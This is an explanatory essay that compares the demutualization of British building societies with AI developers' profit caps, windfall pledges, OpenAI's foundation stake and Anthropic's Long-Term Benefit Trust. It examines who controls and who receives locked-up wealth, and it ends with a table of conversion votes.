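# Lessons from demutualization for capped-profit and windfall pledges by AI developers

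## Mutuals, profit caps and windfall pledges

A mutual is an organization owned by its customers, who are usually called members. Policyholders own a mutual insurer, and savers and borrowers own a building society, the British form of mutual mortgage lender. A mutual has no outside shareholders, so its profits either go back to the members through better prices or stay in the organization as reserves, which no individual member can withdraw. Reserves can grow large over several generations. From 1989 the members of many British building societies voted to turn their societies into ordinary companies, a process called demutualization, and to share the reserves among themselves.

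Some AI developers have made promises about wealth that mostly does not exist yet. They and researchers who advise on the subject have proposed sharing the gains from very powerful AI with humanity through limits on investors' profits, advance pledges, charitable foundations and trusts. As with a mutual's reserves, most of the people who are supposed to benefit cannot vote on what happens to the money.

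### A savings and loan club

Suppose 100 people form a club. Each pays in £1,000, and the club lends the £100,000 to members who want to buy a home. Borrowers pay 5 per cent a year, which brings in £5,000. Savers earn 4 per cent, which costs £4,000, and running the club costs another £600. That leaves a profit of £400. The members could take the £400 as slightly higher interest, but they keep it in the club because they have no shareholders to turn to if a few borrowers stop paying.

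After fifty years, the reserves are £20,000, ignoring any interest earned on them. Members who left in that time took back their £1,000 but no share of the reserves, and their replacements paid in only £1,000.

The residual claim is the right to whatever is left after an organization has paid its debts and met its contracts. Shareholders hold it in a company, and members hold it jointly in the club. If the club closed, it would repay the £100,000 of savings and have £20,000 left, or £200 for each member at the time, whether they had joined fifty years ago or the month before. While the club stays open, nobody gets the £200. Members benefit from the reserves only through a safer club and somewhat better rates, and so will next year's members.

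Real mutuals keep profits for much the same reason. The Building Societies Association, the trade body for British societies, cites mutuals' difficulty in raising outside capital. For most of their history, the law also made it very hard for members to get at the reserves. Cook, Deakin and Hughes (2001), in *Mutuality and Corporate Governance*, argue that the old rules effectively locked the surplus away from any particular generation of members. On their account, the members' residual claim was almost entirely theoretical, and most societies behaved like nonprofits, which have no owners.

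Customers may want to own a firm so that outside owners can't exploit them. Hansmann (2006), in *Ownership and Organizational Form*, gives life insurance as an example. An insurer collects premiums for decades in return for a promise to pay when the customer dies. Outside owners have a reason to gamble with the premiums or pay them out as dividends, because policyholders bear most of the loss if the money runs out. A mutual insurer has no outside owners, because its policyholders own it. Before states began to regulate insurers' reserves in the mid-nineteenth century, only mutuals could sell whole-life policies in the United States.

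### What happens when a mutual converts

In a typical British conversion, the members voted, a company took over the business, and the members received cash or free shares in exchange for the rights they gave up. This payment, called a windfall, can exceed the reserves because buyers of the new shares also pay for the profits they expect the business to earn. Abbey National, then the second-largest building society, converted in 1989, and Halifax, the largest, followed in 1997. People who join a mutual to collect a windfall are called carpetbaggers. The club example shows why this is attractive, since one month's membership is worth as much as fifty years'.

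Conversion does not always produce a windfall for members. When an American mutual savings bank converts, its depositors get only the first chance to buy the new shares. Organizations other than mortgage lenders have also converted, including more than 200 American life insurers since 1930, many farm cooperatives, and most of the large stock exchanges, which used to belong to the brokers who traded on them.

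Conversion changes who is in charge as well as who gets paid. Members of a building society have traditionally had one vote each, whatever the size of their savings. Shareholders in the successor company vote in proportion to their shares, which they can sell to people who have never been customers.

### What AI developers have promised

In writing about AI, "windfall" refers to profits so large that only a transformative technology could earn them, not to payments to members.

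A profit cap limits investors' total return, with everything above the limit going to a charity. OpenAI adopted one when it set up a profit-making arm under its nonprofit parent, limiting first-round investors to 100 times their investment (OpenAI 2019). If a $10 million stake earned $3 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion. OpenAI replaced the capped returns with ordinary stock in October 2025.

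A windfall clause is a firm's advance commitment to give away part of any windfall profits. In *The Windfall Clause* (2019), O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues proposed that AI firms sign one before any of them has a serious prospect of such profits, while the promise still costs them little. The share owed would rise as a firm's profits grew relative to the world economy.

A foundation can also own part of a developer. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring gave the OpenAI Foundation, formerly the nonprofit parent, an initial 26 per cent of the profit-making company. It also gave the foundation a warrant, which is a right to further shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Its equity and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it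 made grants of about $41 million during the year (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026).

A trust that elects directors works differently, because it need not own anything of financial value. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has given the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to elect a majority of its board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Their power comes from a special class of stock, which has no economic rights according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing. Shares that carry power over the board but no right to profits are called control shares.

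Both OpenAI's profit-making company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. But Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that this form allows directors to weigh the public interest without making them directly accountable to anyone except stockholders. It gave this as a reason for creating the trust.

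### Who can vote and who cannot

The savings club and the AI companies have the same problem. People who can vote or sign agreements currently control wealth meant for people who cannot.

In the club, a hundred members could vote themselves £200 each. The main losers would be future borrowers, who would have had a safer lender and perhaps cheaper loans. They have no vote, and most do not know the club exists. A profit cap creates a similar conflict over larger sums. The investor in the example above gives up $2 billion under the cap. If the investor, the staff and the managers can agree to lift it, the gain goes to people involved in the decision, who know exactly what they stand to receive. The loss falls on the nonprofit's intended beneficiaries, each of whom would have received a tiny part of the money at some uncertain date.

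Anthropic's 2023 account describes a related gap. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over terms. The general public has no contract with the company, so it cannot charge for the harms it suffers or pay for the benefits it enjoys. Under ordinary corporate law, it also cannot elect, remove or sue the directors.

A nonprofit's board, trustees or state attorneys general can sometimes act for absent beneficiaries. OpenAI, for example, negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware for nearly a year before its restructuring. But these representatives have positions, advisers and pressures of their own, and how well they serve the beneficiaries has to be established in each case.

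People who change these rules need not be acting in bad faith. OpenAI said it adopted the cap in 2019 because it needed to raise billions of dollars for computing power while still serving its mission, and that it later replaced the cap with stock because it needed to raise capital and keep talented staff. Current stakeholders, meaning the members, investors, staff and managers who can influence an organization today, may sincerely believe that a change in the rules is good for everyone, but they also gain financially from it.

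### Locks on money and locks on control

A lock is any legal rule that stops those now in control from paying out assets or changing their purpose. The old British statutes acted as one. So does the charitable assignment, in which a new member agrees to pass any future windfall to a charity. Many of the remaining building societies adopted it when carpetbaggers began to target them. A windfall clause would be a contractual lock.

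Most governance safeguards can be undone, so it matters who has the power to undo them. According to the 2023 account of Anthropic's trust, sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company regarded the structure as an experiment and wanted a way to correct it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, people with a stake in the company still have the final say.

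A lock can protect who receives a firm's value or who controls the firm. Hansmann defines a firm's owners as the people who hold both the right to control it and the right to its net earnings. By control he means the formal right to elect the board and approve major transactions, even if the owners exercise it weakly and leave the managers to run the firm. The AI arrangements divide these two rights in several ways.

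| Arrangement | Money: who receives the value | Control: who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | Shareholders | Shareholders, through the directors they elect |
| Mutual | Members, through better prices; the reserves stay inside | Members, usually with one vote each |
| Profit cap (OpenAI, 2019) | Investors and staff up to the cap, the nonprofit above it | The nonprofit's board |
| Windfall clause (proposal) | Shareholders, with a rising share of windfall profits going to the public good | Whoever controlled the firm before |
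| Foundation with a stake (OpenAI since 2025) | All stockholders in proportion, including the foundation | The foundation, which appoints the directors |
| Trust with control shares (Anthropic) | Shareholders; the trust receives nothing | The trust elects most directors, stockholders the rest |

Unlike the trust, a windfall clause protects money but leaves control of the firm unchanged. This is a weakness because the people who run a firm have considerable influence over how much profit it reports and where. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that firms could escape the clause through contractual loopholes or strategic accounting. They think careful drafting would help with part of the problem, but that the clause alone can't stop a firm determined to break its word.

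Anthropic's trust protects control of the company but leaves the money with shareholders, and its power over the board does not entitle the public to a payment. The company expects the trustees to consider long-term matters, such as whether its leaders have good reason to test new models carefully instead of rushing to be first.

The standard economic objection to splitting the two rights, as Hansmann puts it, is that people who control a firm but have no claim on its earnings have little incentive to maximize them and may run it badly. This is why most firms have owners, who hold both rights, and nonprofits are the exception. For a pledge to humanity, the weak incentive is partly intended, because a trustee who gains nothing from higher profits has no financial reason to break the promise. But the trustee also loses nothing personally if the promise lapses, and so may not fight hard for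 it.

Control may also be worth something that money cannot replace. OpenAI once planned to have its nonprofit give up control of the business, but later dropped the plan. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the nonprofit mattered because it sat inside a company building AI, and that no sum would easily make up for losing that position. If she is right, a restructuring could leave a foundation very rich but without what made it useful. Otherwise, a large enough endowment could do more good than keeping control.

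### An analogy to be tested

The analogy between mutuals and AI developers may fail in places. A building society's reserves were real money left by earlier members, while windfall profits are hypothetical, though OpenAI's foundation already holds a stake that has been valued. A mutual's members were its legal owners and could claim the reserves with some justice, but humanity at large has no such claim on an AI company. Investors in an AI company have put capital at risk, so they have a better argument for a share of the gains than a carpetbagger who had opened a savings account a month earlier.

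The legal restrictions also differ. An Act of Parliament imposed the British one, and Parliament lifted it in 1986. The restrictions on AI developers consist mainly of contracts, company charters and the American law of charities and trusts, so other people have the power to lift them.

It is also unsettled whether opening the British lock did harm. Cook and colleagues describe two views of the conversions. In the first, a modern, efficient kind of company replaced an archaic one that rigid regulation had preserved for too long. In the second, the conversions destroyed a kind of institution that was good at providing cheap, low-risk, long-term loans, and mainly benefited managers and carpetbaggers. They favour the second view, but a reader who accepts the first will see less reason to want strong locks on anything.

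The analogy between mutuals and AI developers is probably closer for money than for control. The people who controlled a building society decided its mortgage rates, branch closures and mergers, while those who control an AI developer may decide whether to release a dangerous system. No members' vote in the 1990s involved a decision of that kind.

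## How building societies built up reserves and how the law opened them

### Societies that closed when everyone had a house

The earliest British building societies, which historians call terminating societies, left no reserves because they closed once every member had a house. The first known one began in 1775 at the Golden Cross Inn in Birmingham. *Carpetbaggers and Credit Unions* (Dayson, 2002) describes how these societies worked. A group of men bought land together and paid in regular savings. When they had enough for one house, they built it and drew lots to decide who would own it. The winner moved in and kept paying. The group repeated this until everybody had a house, which often took fifteen years or more.

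Suppose twenty members each pay £6 a year and a house costs £120. Their savings will build one house a year, so the last member waits twenty years. If members who already have a house pay extra, the wait is shorter and there may be money left over at the end. According to Cook and colleagues, the members divided any surplus equally before closing. They had paid for it themselves, and there were no later members who could lose by the division.

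These societies were awkward for anyone who did not stay from beginning to end. Newcomers had to pay in at once what the others had paid over the years, and leaving early was expensive. Some members fell ill or died before the last house was built. The societies depended on trust, and it helped that a man who stopped paying after he got his house would have to go on living among the people he had cheated.

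### Societies that never had to close

The Metropolitan Equitable, which opened in 1845, was the first permanent society. Its designer, a man named James, saw that savers and borrowers need not be the same people. Some savers did not want a house and would be happy with interest on their money, while borrowers would rather repay a loan than save for years first. The society could continue indefinitely as long as savers paid in more than borrowers took out. The *Building Societies Act 1962* still recognized both terminating and permanent societies, and defined a permanent society as one whose rules set no date or result at which it must end.

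A permanent building society has no closing date at which to share out its surplus, so profits pass from one set of members to the next, as in the savings club.

A permanent society also had a greater need for reserves, because its savers could usually withdraw at short notice while its loans ran for decades. Issuing shares did not bring in permanent capital, because in building society law a "share" is a savings account, and its holder gets back the money deposited plus interest. Societies could later add some long-term debt, but retained profit remained their main capital.

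One critic complained in 1851 that permanent societies lacked the complete equality of the older, terminating ones. Many permanent societies favoured savers by charging borrowers heavily, and some classed borrowers as customers, which took away their vote. Dayson notes that working-class members often stayed with terminating societies, partly because a fixed lifespan gave them a sense of control. In 1873 there were still 959 terminating societies and 540 permanent ones.

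After a series of scandals, a Royal Commission investigated the societies and reported in 1872. It concluded that mutuality was no longer essential to them but advised against turning them into ordinary companies, reasoning that the company form suited businesses that needed capital at the start, whereas a society could grow from very small beginnings. But it thought a society might one day become a company in all but name, "when the capital overshadows altogether the membership". Supporters of conversion made much the same argument 120 years later.

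The number of societies then fell from more than 2,200 in 1900 to 481 in 1970 and 130 in 1988, as the survivors grew and took over others. Their best years were from 1955 to 1980, when few other institutions competed to lend to home buyers and a cartel held interest rates in line. Home ownership also rose, from about a quarter of homes in 1950 to half in 1970.

Cook and colleagues repeat a 1996 estimate that the societies had built up reserves of £16 billion by the mid-1990s. The figure is second-hand and only a rough guide. Members eventually received much more than that, over £30 billion in cash and shares between the mid-1990s and 1998 according to Dayson, even though several large societies never converted. Most of the difference presumably came from what buyers of the new shares paid for future profits.

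### Why nobody could take the money

Before 1986, no statute set aside building societies' reserves for future members. The reserves were safe because the members at the time, who held the residual claim, had almost no practical way to wind up or sell a society.

One obstacle was the narrow purpose the law allowed. Under the 1962 Act, a society existed to raise money from its members and lend it to members on the security of land. Two legal writers in 1976 called this a "statutory straight-jacket". A society could merge with another, but it could not turn itself into a bank or hand its business to one.

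The rules made it hard for anyone to gain control of a society. Each member had one vote, so an outsider who deposited £1 million had the same say as someone with £200, and nobody could buy another member's account. Ordinary members had little reason to organize, since an organizer would have done the work and shared the benefit with hundreds of thousands of others.

Members could close a society by signing an instrument of dissolution, but this took three quarters of the members, holding at least two thirds of the shares. In a society with a million members, that meant 750,000 signatures, and anyone who ignored the letter in effect counted as a no. Members could also vote to wind up the society at a special meeting, but only under court supervision. A society could write an easier procedure into its own rules, but few managers would have wanted to propose one, because it would have made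 their jobs easier to abolish. In practice, societies ended when they failed and a stronger one absorbed them.

Cook and colleagues think this was a good bargain for people of modest means. Savers gave up any real claim on the surplus and in return took almost no risk. Borrowers got a loan lasting decades from a lender that nobody could break up for cash.

The same rules made managers hard to remove or question. In 1982 Punt, a member of the Nationwide society, began asking about directors' expenses. The society changed its rules on proxy votes, and he challenged this in the High Court and lost. More than 500 members came to the next annual meeting and questioned the board for five hours. Regulators put some limit on what managers could do, as did the ease with which savers could move their money elsewhere. But rules that keep members from the reserves also give them less reason to watch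 the people who manage the reserves.

### Owners in name

Hansmann's theory of ownership, which Cook and colleagues apply to building societies, offers an explanation for why customers would own a firm whose surplus they could not touch. A firm deals with several groups, including investors, workers, suppliers and customers. Usually one group owns the firm and the others deal with it by contract. Hansmann compares two costs for each group.

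The cost of contracting is what a group stands to lose by dealing with a firm that someone else owns. For example, the firm may have a monopoly or know things that its customers cannot check. The cost of ownership is what the group would spend or waste in running the firm itself. Owners have to supervise managers, settle disagreements and bear the risk of failure. In Hansmann's account, firms tend to end up with the owners who make the total of the two costs lowest.

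Early in the nineteenth century, savers had the same problem as buyers of life insurance, because most investor-owned banks put deposits into speculative ventures. Savers could avoid this by owning the institution themselves. A terminating society was also easy for its members to run, because they came from the same district, often knew each other, and all wanted a house.

A large permanent society still protected its savers, but its members were strangers, and savers wanted high interest rates while borrowers wanted low ones. Most members took no part in running the society and left it to boards that in effect chose their own successors. Hansmann argues that it can be efficient to leave ownership with passive owners like these, since they at least know that nobody else owns the firm. Another solution is to have no owners, as in American mutual savings banks, where directors held the assets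 in trust for depositors, who had no vote. Members of British societies did have a vote, but by the twentieth century a large society worked much like an American savings bank, and so resembled a nonprofit.

Hansmann's theory can support either side of the later argument about conversion. He argues that mutuals lost much of their advantage once governments regulated banks and insured deposits, so the form may have outlived its purpose. But he also found that American mutual lenders were converting in the 1980s just as investor-owned banks were starting to look less efficient overall than mutuals. The mutuals' much lower failure rate more than offset their weaker cost control.

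Even if investors would run a society better in future, it does not follow that its current members should get the reserves. Hansmann's costs concern only who should own a firm from now on, so they can't show who deserves a surplus that earlier customers left.

### The Building Societies Act 1986

Competition from banks ended the old rules. Banks raised their share of the mortgage market from 8 per cent in 1980 to 36 per cent in 1982, and the societies responded by asking for the right to offer bank services. In 1983 a report for the Building Societies Association (BSA) recommended looser rules, including the option to convert. The government wanted most societies to keep taking savings and lending for house purchase, but it reasoned that members owned their societies and so should be able to vote to change them. Cook and colleagues point out that this argument was relatively new, because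 members' ownership had until then been largely theoretical.

Under section 97 of the Act, a society could transfer its whole business either to a new company it had formed for the purpose, which regulators call a conversion, or to an existing company, which they call a takeover. It had to agree terms with that company, win its members' approval, and obtain confirmation from the Building Societies Commission, a new regulator. On an agreed day, all the society's property, including its reserves, passed to the company along with its debts, and the society ceased to exist. Members' savings became bank deposits of the same amount, and no loans had to be called in.

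A newly formed company also had protection from takeover. For five years no person could hold more than 15 per cent of its shares.

Under the *Building Societies Act 1986*, the Commission had to confirm a transfer unless members had lacked important information, the vote did not represent their views, the new company was unlikely to keep its licence as a bank, or the society had broken the rules of the procedure. Members settled by vote whether the transfer was a good idea and the terms were fair. The Commission could not judge those questions, according to *Transfer procedures* (2015), a guide from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which now supervises societies.

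Future members therefore depended on the board. According to the guide, a transfer could start only with a proposal from the directors, who must weigh the interests of members "both present and future". The Commission had put this duty into its guidance by April 1998, by which time eight of the ten societies that left the sector had already gone.

### How many votes it took

Savers and borrowers voted separately. A simple majority of the borrowers who voted was enough, with no minimum turnout. Savers had to pass a special resolution, which takes three quarters of the votes cast, and meet a further test that depended on the type of transfer.

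A conversion also had to meet a minimum turnout. The *Building Societies Act 1986*, as Parliament passed it, required 20 per cent of eligible savers to vote. The Treasury raised this to 50 per cent from 5 December 1997 through the *Building Societies (Transfer Resolutions) Order 1997*. Cook and colleagues give both figures, each correct for its period. A takeover always needed more support. Either at least half of all eligible savers or the holders of 90 per cent of the value of their shares had to vote in favour. The Commission could waive this test to protect people's savings, for example if a society was in trouble.

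The last column below gives the smallest share of those eligible who could push each decision through.

| Route | What savers had to do | Smallest share that could carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Dissolution by consent | Three quarters of all members sign, holding two thirds of the shares | 75% |
| Conversion, until 4 December 1997 | Three quarters of votes in favour, on a 20% turnout | 15% |
| Conversion, from 5 December 1997 | Three quarters of votes in favour, on a 50% turnout | 37.5% |
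| Takeover | Three quarters of votes in favour, and yes votes from half of all eligible savers | 50%, or fewer if they held 90% of share value |

The Act therefore gave members a much easier way to reach the reserves than dissolution by consent. Dissolution stayed in the statute with the same high threshold, and nobody could use it to move a society's business into a company unless the Commission agreed. Conversion also gave members access to the reserves, but it needed the support of as few as 15 per cent of eligible savers.

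Abbey National was the first society to convert. Dayson reports that 64.6 per cent of its savers voted and 89.5 per cent of them were in favour, which means about 58 per cent of everyone entitled to vote supported conversion. That result would also have met the stricter test for a takeover and the turnout rule of 1997. It would have failed the old rule for dissolution, which required the signatures of three quarters of the members.

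The campaign was unequal. A group of members opposed to the conversion recruited 1,405 supporters, but the board refused to put its leaflets in branches or in the society's mailings. The group did nominate candidates for the board, and the society had to send out their statements. Members backed the board's own candidates by three to one and the conversion by nine to one. The missing leaflets may explain some of that gap, but it may equally reflect the free shares, which depended on the conversion vote and not on who sat on the board.

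### The two-year rule and the Abbey National case

Parliament had foreseen that people might join a society just before it converted. The Act limited what a society could give its members on conversion, and most of the limits were in section 100.

In a takeover, only savers who had been members for at least two years could receive cash. In a conversion, the only cash members could receive was a compulsory bonus for savers who were not entitled to vote, such as children. The Act based that bonus on the ratio of the society's reserves to its total savings. If reserves came to 5 per cent of savings, a child with £1,000 in an account would get £50.

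That left shares in the new company. Under section 100(8), only members of two years' standing could receive rights to acquire shares "in priority to other subscribers". Lawyers at the time understood that the rule was meant to discourage a rush of money into any society rumoured to be converting, and to make it harder for directors to buy votes with bonuses.

Abbey National wanted to give free shares to all its members, including those who had joined within the two years. In 1989 it arranged what Dayson calls a "friendly" case with the Commission to find out whether it could. The case depended on the meaning of the words "in priority to other subscribers". A member who had joined a month earlier would get free shares while the public had to pay for them, which looks like priority.

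The Vice-Chancellor, the judge who heard the case, found the provision very obscure. He accepted that Parliament had meant to stop newer members from gaining some kind of priority. But he held that "other subscribers" meant only the people to whom the transfer document itself gave rights to subscribe for shares, not the general public. The rule therefore barred giving newer members priority over those people, but not over anyone else.

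Abbey National's scheme gave the same free allocation to every qualifying member, so no member came ahead of another. A society could therefore include newcomers as long as it treated them as well as everybody else, which was nearly the opposite of what the rule seems to have been meant to achieve. Most societies let anyone open an account, and a saver generally needed only £100 to vote, so membership was now a cheap way to get a share of the reserves.

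Ministers did not object. In July 1989 Peter Lilley told the House of Commons that who received shares was a commercial decision for the board (Hansard, 18 July 1989). In November another minister said that the Commission's latest guidance did not call schemes like Abbey National's into question (Hansard, 9 November 1989).

The two-year rule for cash was clearer, and the High Court enforced it. In 1994 Lloyds Bank agreed to take over the Cheltenham & Gloucester and pay its members cash. The Independent's *Law Report* (1994) explains that the court barred payments to anyone who had been a member for less than two years, whichever company in the Lloyds group made them. Cheltenham & Gloucester had to change its plans. A newcomer could therefore profit when a society floated on the stock market but not when a bank bought it for cash.

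The court considered the share rule again in *Building Societies Commission v Halifax Building Society* (1995), which concerned a plan to give every member a fixed number of free shares, however long they had belonged. Halifax converted in 1997. By then, any real limit on newcomers came from the cut-off dates that boards chose. Woolwich announced a date that had already passed, which shut out 35,000 savers.

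Parliament eventually fixed the rule with a 2013 Act that removed the words about priority. Members can now receive shares only after two years' membership, except for holders of certain long-term securities. By 2013, no society had converted for thirteen years.

### The conversions

Mark Boleat, a specialist on the sector, wrote in 1987 that people generally expected no more than a handful of societies to convert, if any. That looked right for some years. After Abbey National left the sector in 1989, no other society followed until 1995, and the housing recession of the early 1990s quietened talk of conversion. Then eight left in under four years, several of them after the Cheltenham & Gloucester deal had shown members how much their votes might be worth. The dates below come from the BSA.

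| Date | Society | How it left | Test for savers, besides a three-quarters majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | Abbey National | Converted | 20% turnout |
| August 1995 | Cheltenham & Gloucester | Taken over by Lloyds Bank | Takeover test |
| August 1996 | National & Provincial | Taken over by Abbey National | Takeover test |
| April 1997 | Alliance & Leicester | Converted | 20% turnout |
| June 1997 | Halifax | Converted | 20% turnout |
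| July 1997 | Woolwich | Converted | 20% turnout |
| July 1997 | Bristol & West | Taken over by Bank of Ireland | Takeover test |
| October 1997 | Northern Rock | Converted | 20% turnout |
| April 1999 | Birmingham Midshires | Taken over by Halifax | Takeover test |
| December 2000 | Bradford & Bingley | Converted | 50% turnout |

Five of the six conversions took place under the 20 per cent rule. The Treasury's higher threshold took effect two months after Northern Rock converted, and Bradford & Bingley was the only society that had to meet it.

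Cook and colleagues calculate that the departures since 1995, excluding Bradford & Bingley, removed two thirds of the assets that building societies held in 1994. The figure also excludes Abbey National, which had already left, so the sector's full loss was larger.

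## Why members voted to convert

Boards proposed nearly all the conversions, but members had to approve them, and usually did so by large majorities. Each member chose between a payment now and slightly better interest rates for as long as they stayed a customer.

### A payment now against better rates later

Call the members' windfall W. A converted society has shareholders who expect dividends, so it will probably pay savers a little less and charge borrowers a little more. Call what this costs a member each year b. A loss next year matters less than the same loss today, because money in hand earns interest in the meantime. At an interest rate r, £1 due in T years is worth 1/(1+r)^T now. Adding up T years of losses on this basis gives the point at which the member breaks even:

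W = b(1 − (1+r)^−T)/r

Solved for the number of years, with ln for the natural logarithm, this becomes:

T = −ln(1 − rW/b)/ln(1+r)

If b is no larger than rW, there is no solution, because the interest on the windfall covers the loss every year and the member never falls behind.

In February 1996 Michael Hardern, who founded the campaign Members for Conversion, compared a typical windfall with the benefit of staying mutual. Hardern (1996), in *Oh what a lovely war*, assumed a windfall of £500 and a saver with £5,000. The Nationwide society was offering to keep its savings rates 0.25 percentage points better, which was worth £12.50 a year to this saver. Hardern divided £500 by £12.50 and concluded that the saver would need 40 years of mutuality to break even. His calculation left out the interest the windfall could earn. At 5 per cent interest the saver would never break even, because £12.50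 a year for ever is worth only £250 today. The saver would lose by converting only if the interest rate were below 2.5 per cent, and even at 2 per cent mutuality would take about 80 years to break even.

Borrowers had much more to lose. On a £30,000 mortgage, a rate 0.25 percentage points lower saved £75 a year, and Hardern added £100 a year for the Britannia society's loyalty scheme. A borrower who gave up £175 a year for a £500 windfall would be worse off after about three years.

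Hardern was partisan, but other figures from the time are close to his £175. Cicutti (1997), in *They voted no to pounds 2,000. Why?*, found that a year's interest on a £50,000 loan cost about £170 more at Halifax than at Nationwide, and about £200 more at Alliance & Leicester. According to The Independent, Nationwide charged 8.1 per cent in 1998 and most converted societies charged 8.7 per cent, a difference of £180 a year on a £30,000 loan.

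| Member | Windfall (W) | Yearly loss (b) | Break-even, ignoring interest | Break-even at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saver with £5,000, 0.25% worse off | £500 | £12.50 | 40 years | Never |
| Saver with £5,000, 1% worse off | £1,000 | £50 | 20 years | Never |
| Borrower with £30,000, 0.25% worse off | £500 | £75 | 7 years | 8 years |
| The same borrower, also losing a £100 loyalty benefit | £500 | £175 | 3 years | 3 years |
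| Borrower with £50,000 at Halifax | £2,400 | £170 | 14 years | 25 years |

The second row comes from Neil Jones, a bank consultant quoted in Berwick's *All to play for at the B&B*. Jones was a member of Bradford & Bingley and voted for the cash.

In 1999 the House of Commons Treasury Committee estimated that higher mortgage payments would typically use up a borrower's windfall in four years, a figure that Cook and colleagues repeat. That fits a windfall of £500 and a loss of about £140 a year, but not Halifax, where the average windfall was about £2,400. A borrower who got that much could have paid the higher rate for most of the life of a mortgage before losing money, unless the gap in rates widened. Ordinary savers came out ahead on any of these figures, so Cook and colleagues' claim that only a carpetbagger with a minimum deposit would clearly gain more than he lost seems too strong.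 Some savers may have given up nothing, since Cicutti found that Nationwide's instant-access account paid less on £5,000 than those at Halifax and Woolwich.

Hardern cited estimates from the bank UBS that a society run for no profit could improve both its savings and mortgage rates by 0.5 percentage points, and by a further 1 point for a single year if it handed out surplus capital. For the saver with £5,000, that means £25 a year, worth £500 at a 5 per cent discount rate, plus a single payment of £50. So a society could just about have matched the windfall, but only by adding nothing to its reserves and spending some of them on its present members.

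### Taking the money and moving

The calculation assumes that a member stays with the converted society and accepts its rates. Hardern pointed out that many borrowers would do better to move their mortgage. Lewis (1999) noted in *Are building society prophets getting it wrong on profits?* that members could vote for the windfall and then take their business to another mutual. They would keep the windfall, and the yearly loss would end when they moved.

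On the day of Bradford & Bingley's final vote in July 2000, the Yorkshire society parked a wagon outside the meeting and offered members a mortgage 1 per cent below their own society's rate for two years. Members who switched could still collect the windfall if they left £1,000 on deposit at Bradford & Bingley. According to The Independent's *There's still room for the mutuals*, the Yorkshire's spokesman warned that the remaining societies could absorb these customers only while enough societies were left. Any one member could safely vote to convert and move to another mutual, but if the members of every society did so, there would be no mutuals to move to.

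Members who kept their shares got some of the loss back in dividends. Abbey National gave each qualifying member 100 shares in 1989, and Berwick reports that these had paid £159.25 in dividends by 1999, or about £16 a year. That is more than the £12.50 that Hardern's saver gives up.

Some commentators went further and argued that members should invest the windfall in the stock market, which had risen almost elevenfold in twenty years. This made the windfall look better than it was for most people. In a survey cited by Lewis, more than half of Birmingham Midshires customers planned to spend the whole payment. About a quarter of Woolwich's new shareholders sold their shares immediately.

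### People left out of the sum

Someone who would have joined the society ten years later had no vote on the conversion, gets no windfall, and may pay the higher rate from the first day. Over a 25-year mortgage, a loss of £200 a year is worth about £2,800 when discounted at 5 per cent. This person could look for a cheaper lender, so the actual loss depends on how many mutuals are left by then.

A speaker in a House of Lords debate (Hansard, 2000) called a windfall "the conversion of a long-term benefit into a short-term one". This description omits that the windfall went entirely to existing members, while much of the long-term benefit would have gone to future members.

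Current borrowers came closest to representing future borrowers, since they would also pay the higher rates and they voted separately from savers. At the end of 1997 the remaining societies had only 2.8 million borrowers, compared with 19 million savers. Cook and colleagues suspect that the turnout rule for savers, which Parliament meant as a protection, may have helped conversion by making savers more likely to vote.

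The comparison with AI developers is discouraging. None of the groups that might agree to lift a profit cap (investors, staff and managers) would lose money every year, as the borrowers did, so any resistance has to come from the charity's board or from public officials.

### Carpetbaggers and flat payments

A carpetbagger stood to gain far more from conversion than they would lose through a worse interest rate. Someone with £100 in an account loses 25p a year if the rate is 0.25 percentage points lower, while the shares that Alliance & Leicester gave each member in 1997 were worth £1,355.

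This was possible because the societies still had open membership and many of the payments were flat. Open membership had done no harm while members could not reach the reserves. Flat payments gave a person with £100 as much as a person with £20,000. The Independent's *Who Shares in the Great Pay-Out?* (1999) lists 100 shares per member at Abbey National, 250 at Alliance & Leicester and 500, worth £2,315, at Northern Rock. Payments in cash takeovers tended to follow members' balances more closely. Birmingham Midshires paid as much as £5,400 to savers who had kept £50,000 in their accounts for three years.

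A flat payment made sense for a board that wanted to win the conversion vote. Every member had one vote, so paying more to people with large balances would have cost money without gaining votes. A flat payment was also the safest way to include recent members after the Abbey National judgment.

The newcomers' payouts came out of the long-standing members' share. Suppose a society worth £2 billion has two million members, who would each get £1,000 if it converted. If half a million carpetbaggers join before the cut-off date, everyone gets £800. The newcomers take £400 million in total, and each original member is £200 worse off. The original members still have good reason to vote yes, because they get nothing if the society doesn't convert.

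Savers put money into any society that looked likely to convert. In 1997 the South China Morning Post's *Customers win in banking battle* described people putting £1,000 or more into every society on the list. Some later stopped waiting for boards to act and campaigned for conversion themselves. Most societies required only 50 signatures to put a resolution to members, and campaigners collected them through websites.

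In July 1999 the Treasury Committee proposed that only people who had been members for at least two years should receive a windfall. The government rejected this and all but one of the committee's other proposals, according to Mortgage Solutions (1999). By then many societies were making their own rules to keep carpetbaggers out, such as the charitable assignment.

### How members voted

Woolwich was a typical board-led conversion. *Conversion of Woolwich wins 95% backing* (Cicutti, 1997) describes a meeting of at least 1,000 people, many of whom applauded the speeches against the plan. One speaker argued that a mutual could offer better rates because it paid no dividends, and others objected to the £50 million cost of converting. But postal votes had already decided the outcome. The free shares turned out to be worth just over £1,500 on average.

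Nationwide's board wanted to stay mutual, and rebels had to force a vote. The table compares these votes with two others in which members went against or followed their boards.

| Vote | Board's view | For conversion | Against | Windfall on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woolwich, February 1997 | For | 95% | 5% | At least £850 |
| Nationwide, July 1997 (board election) | Against | About 30% | About 70% | Up to £2,000 |
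| Nationwide, 1998 | Against | 49.2% | 50.8% | About £2,000 |
| Bradford & Bingley, April 1999 | Against | 62% | 38% | £2,000, according to campaigners |
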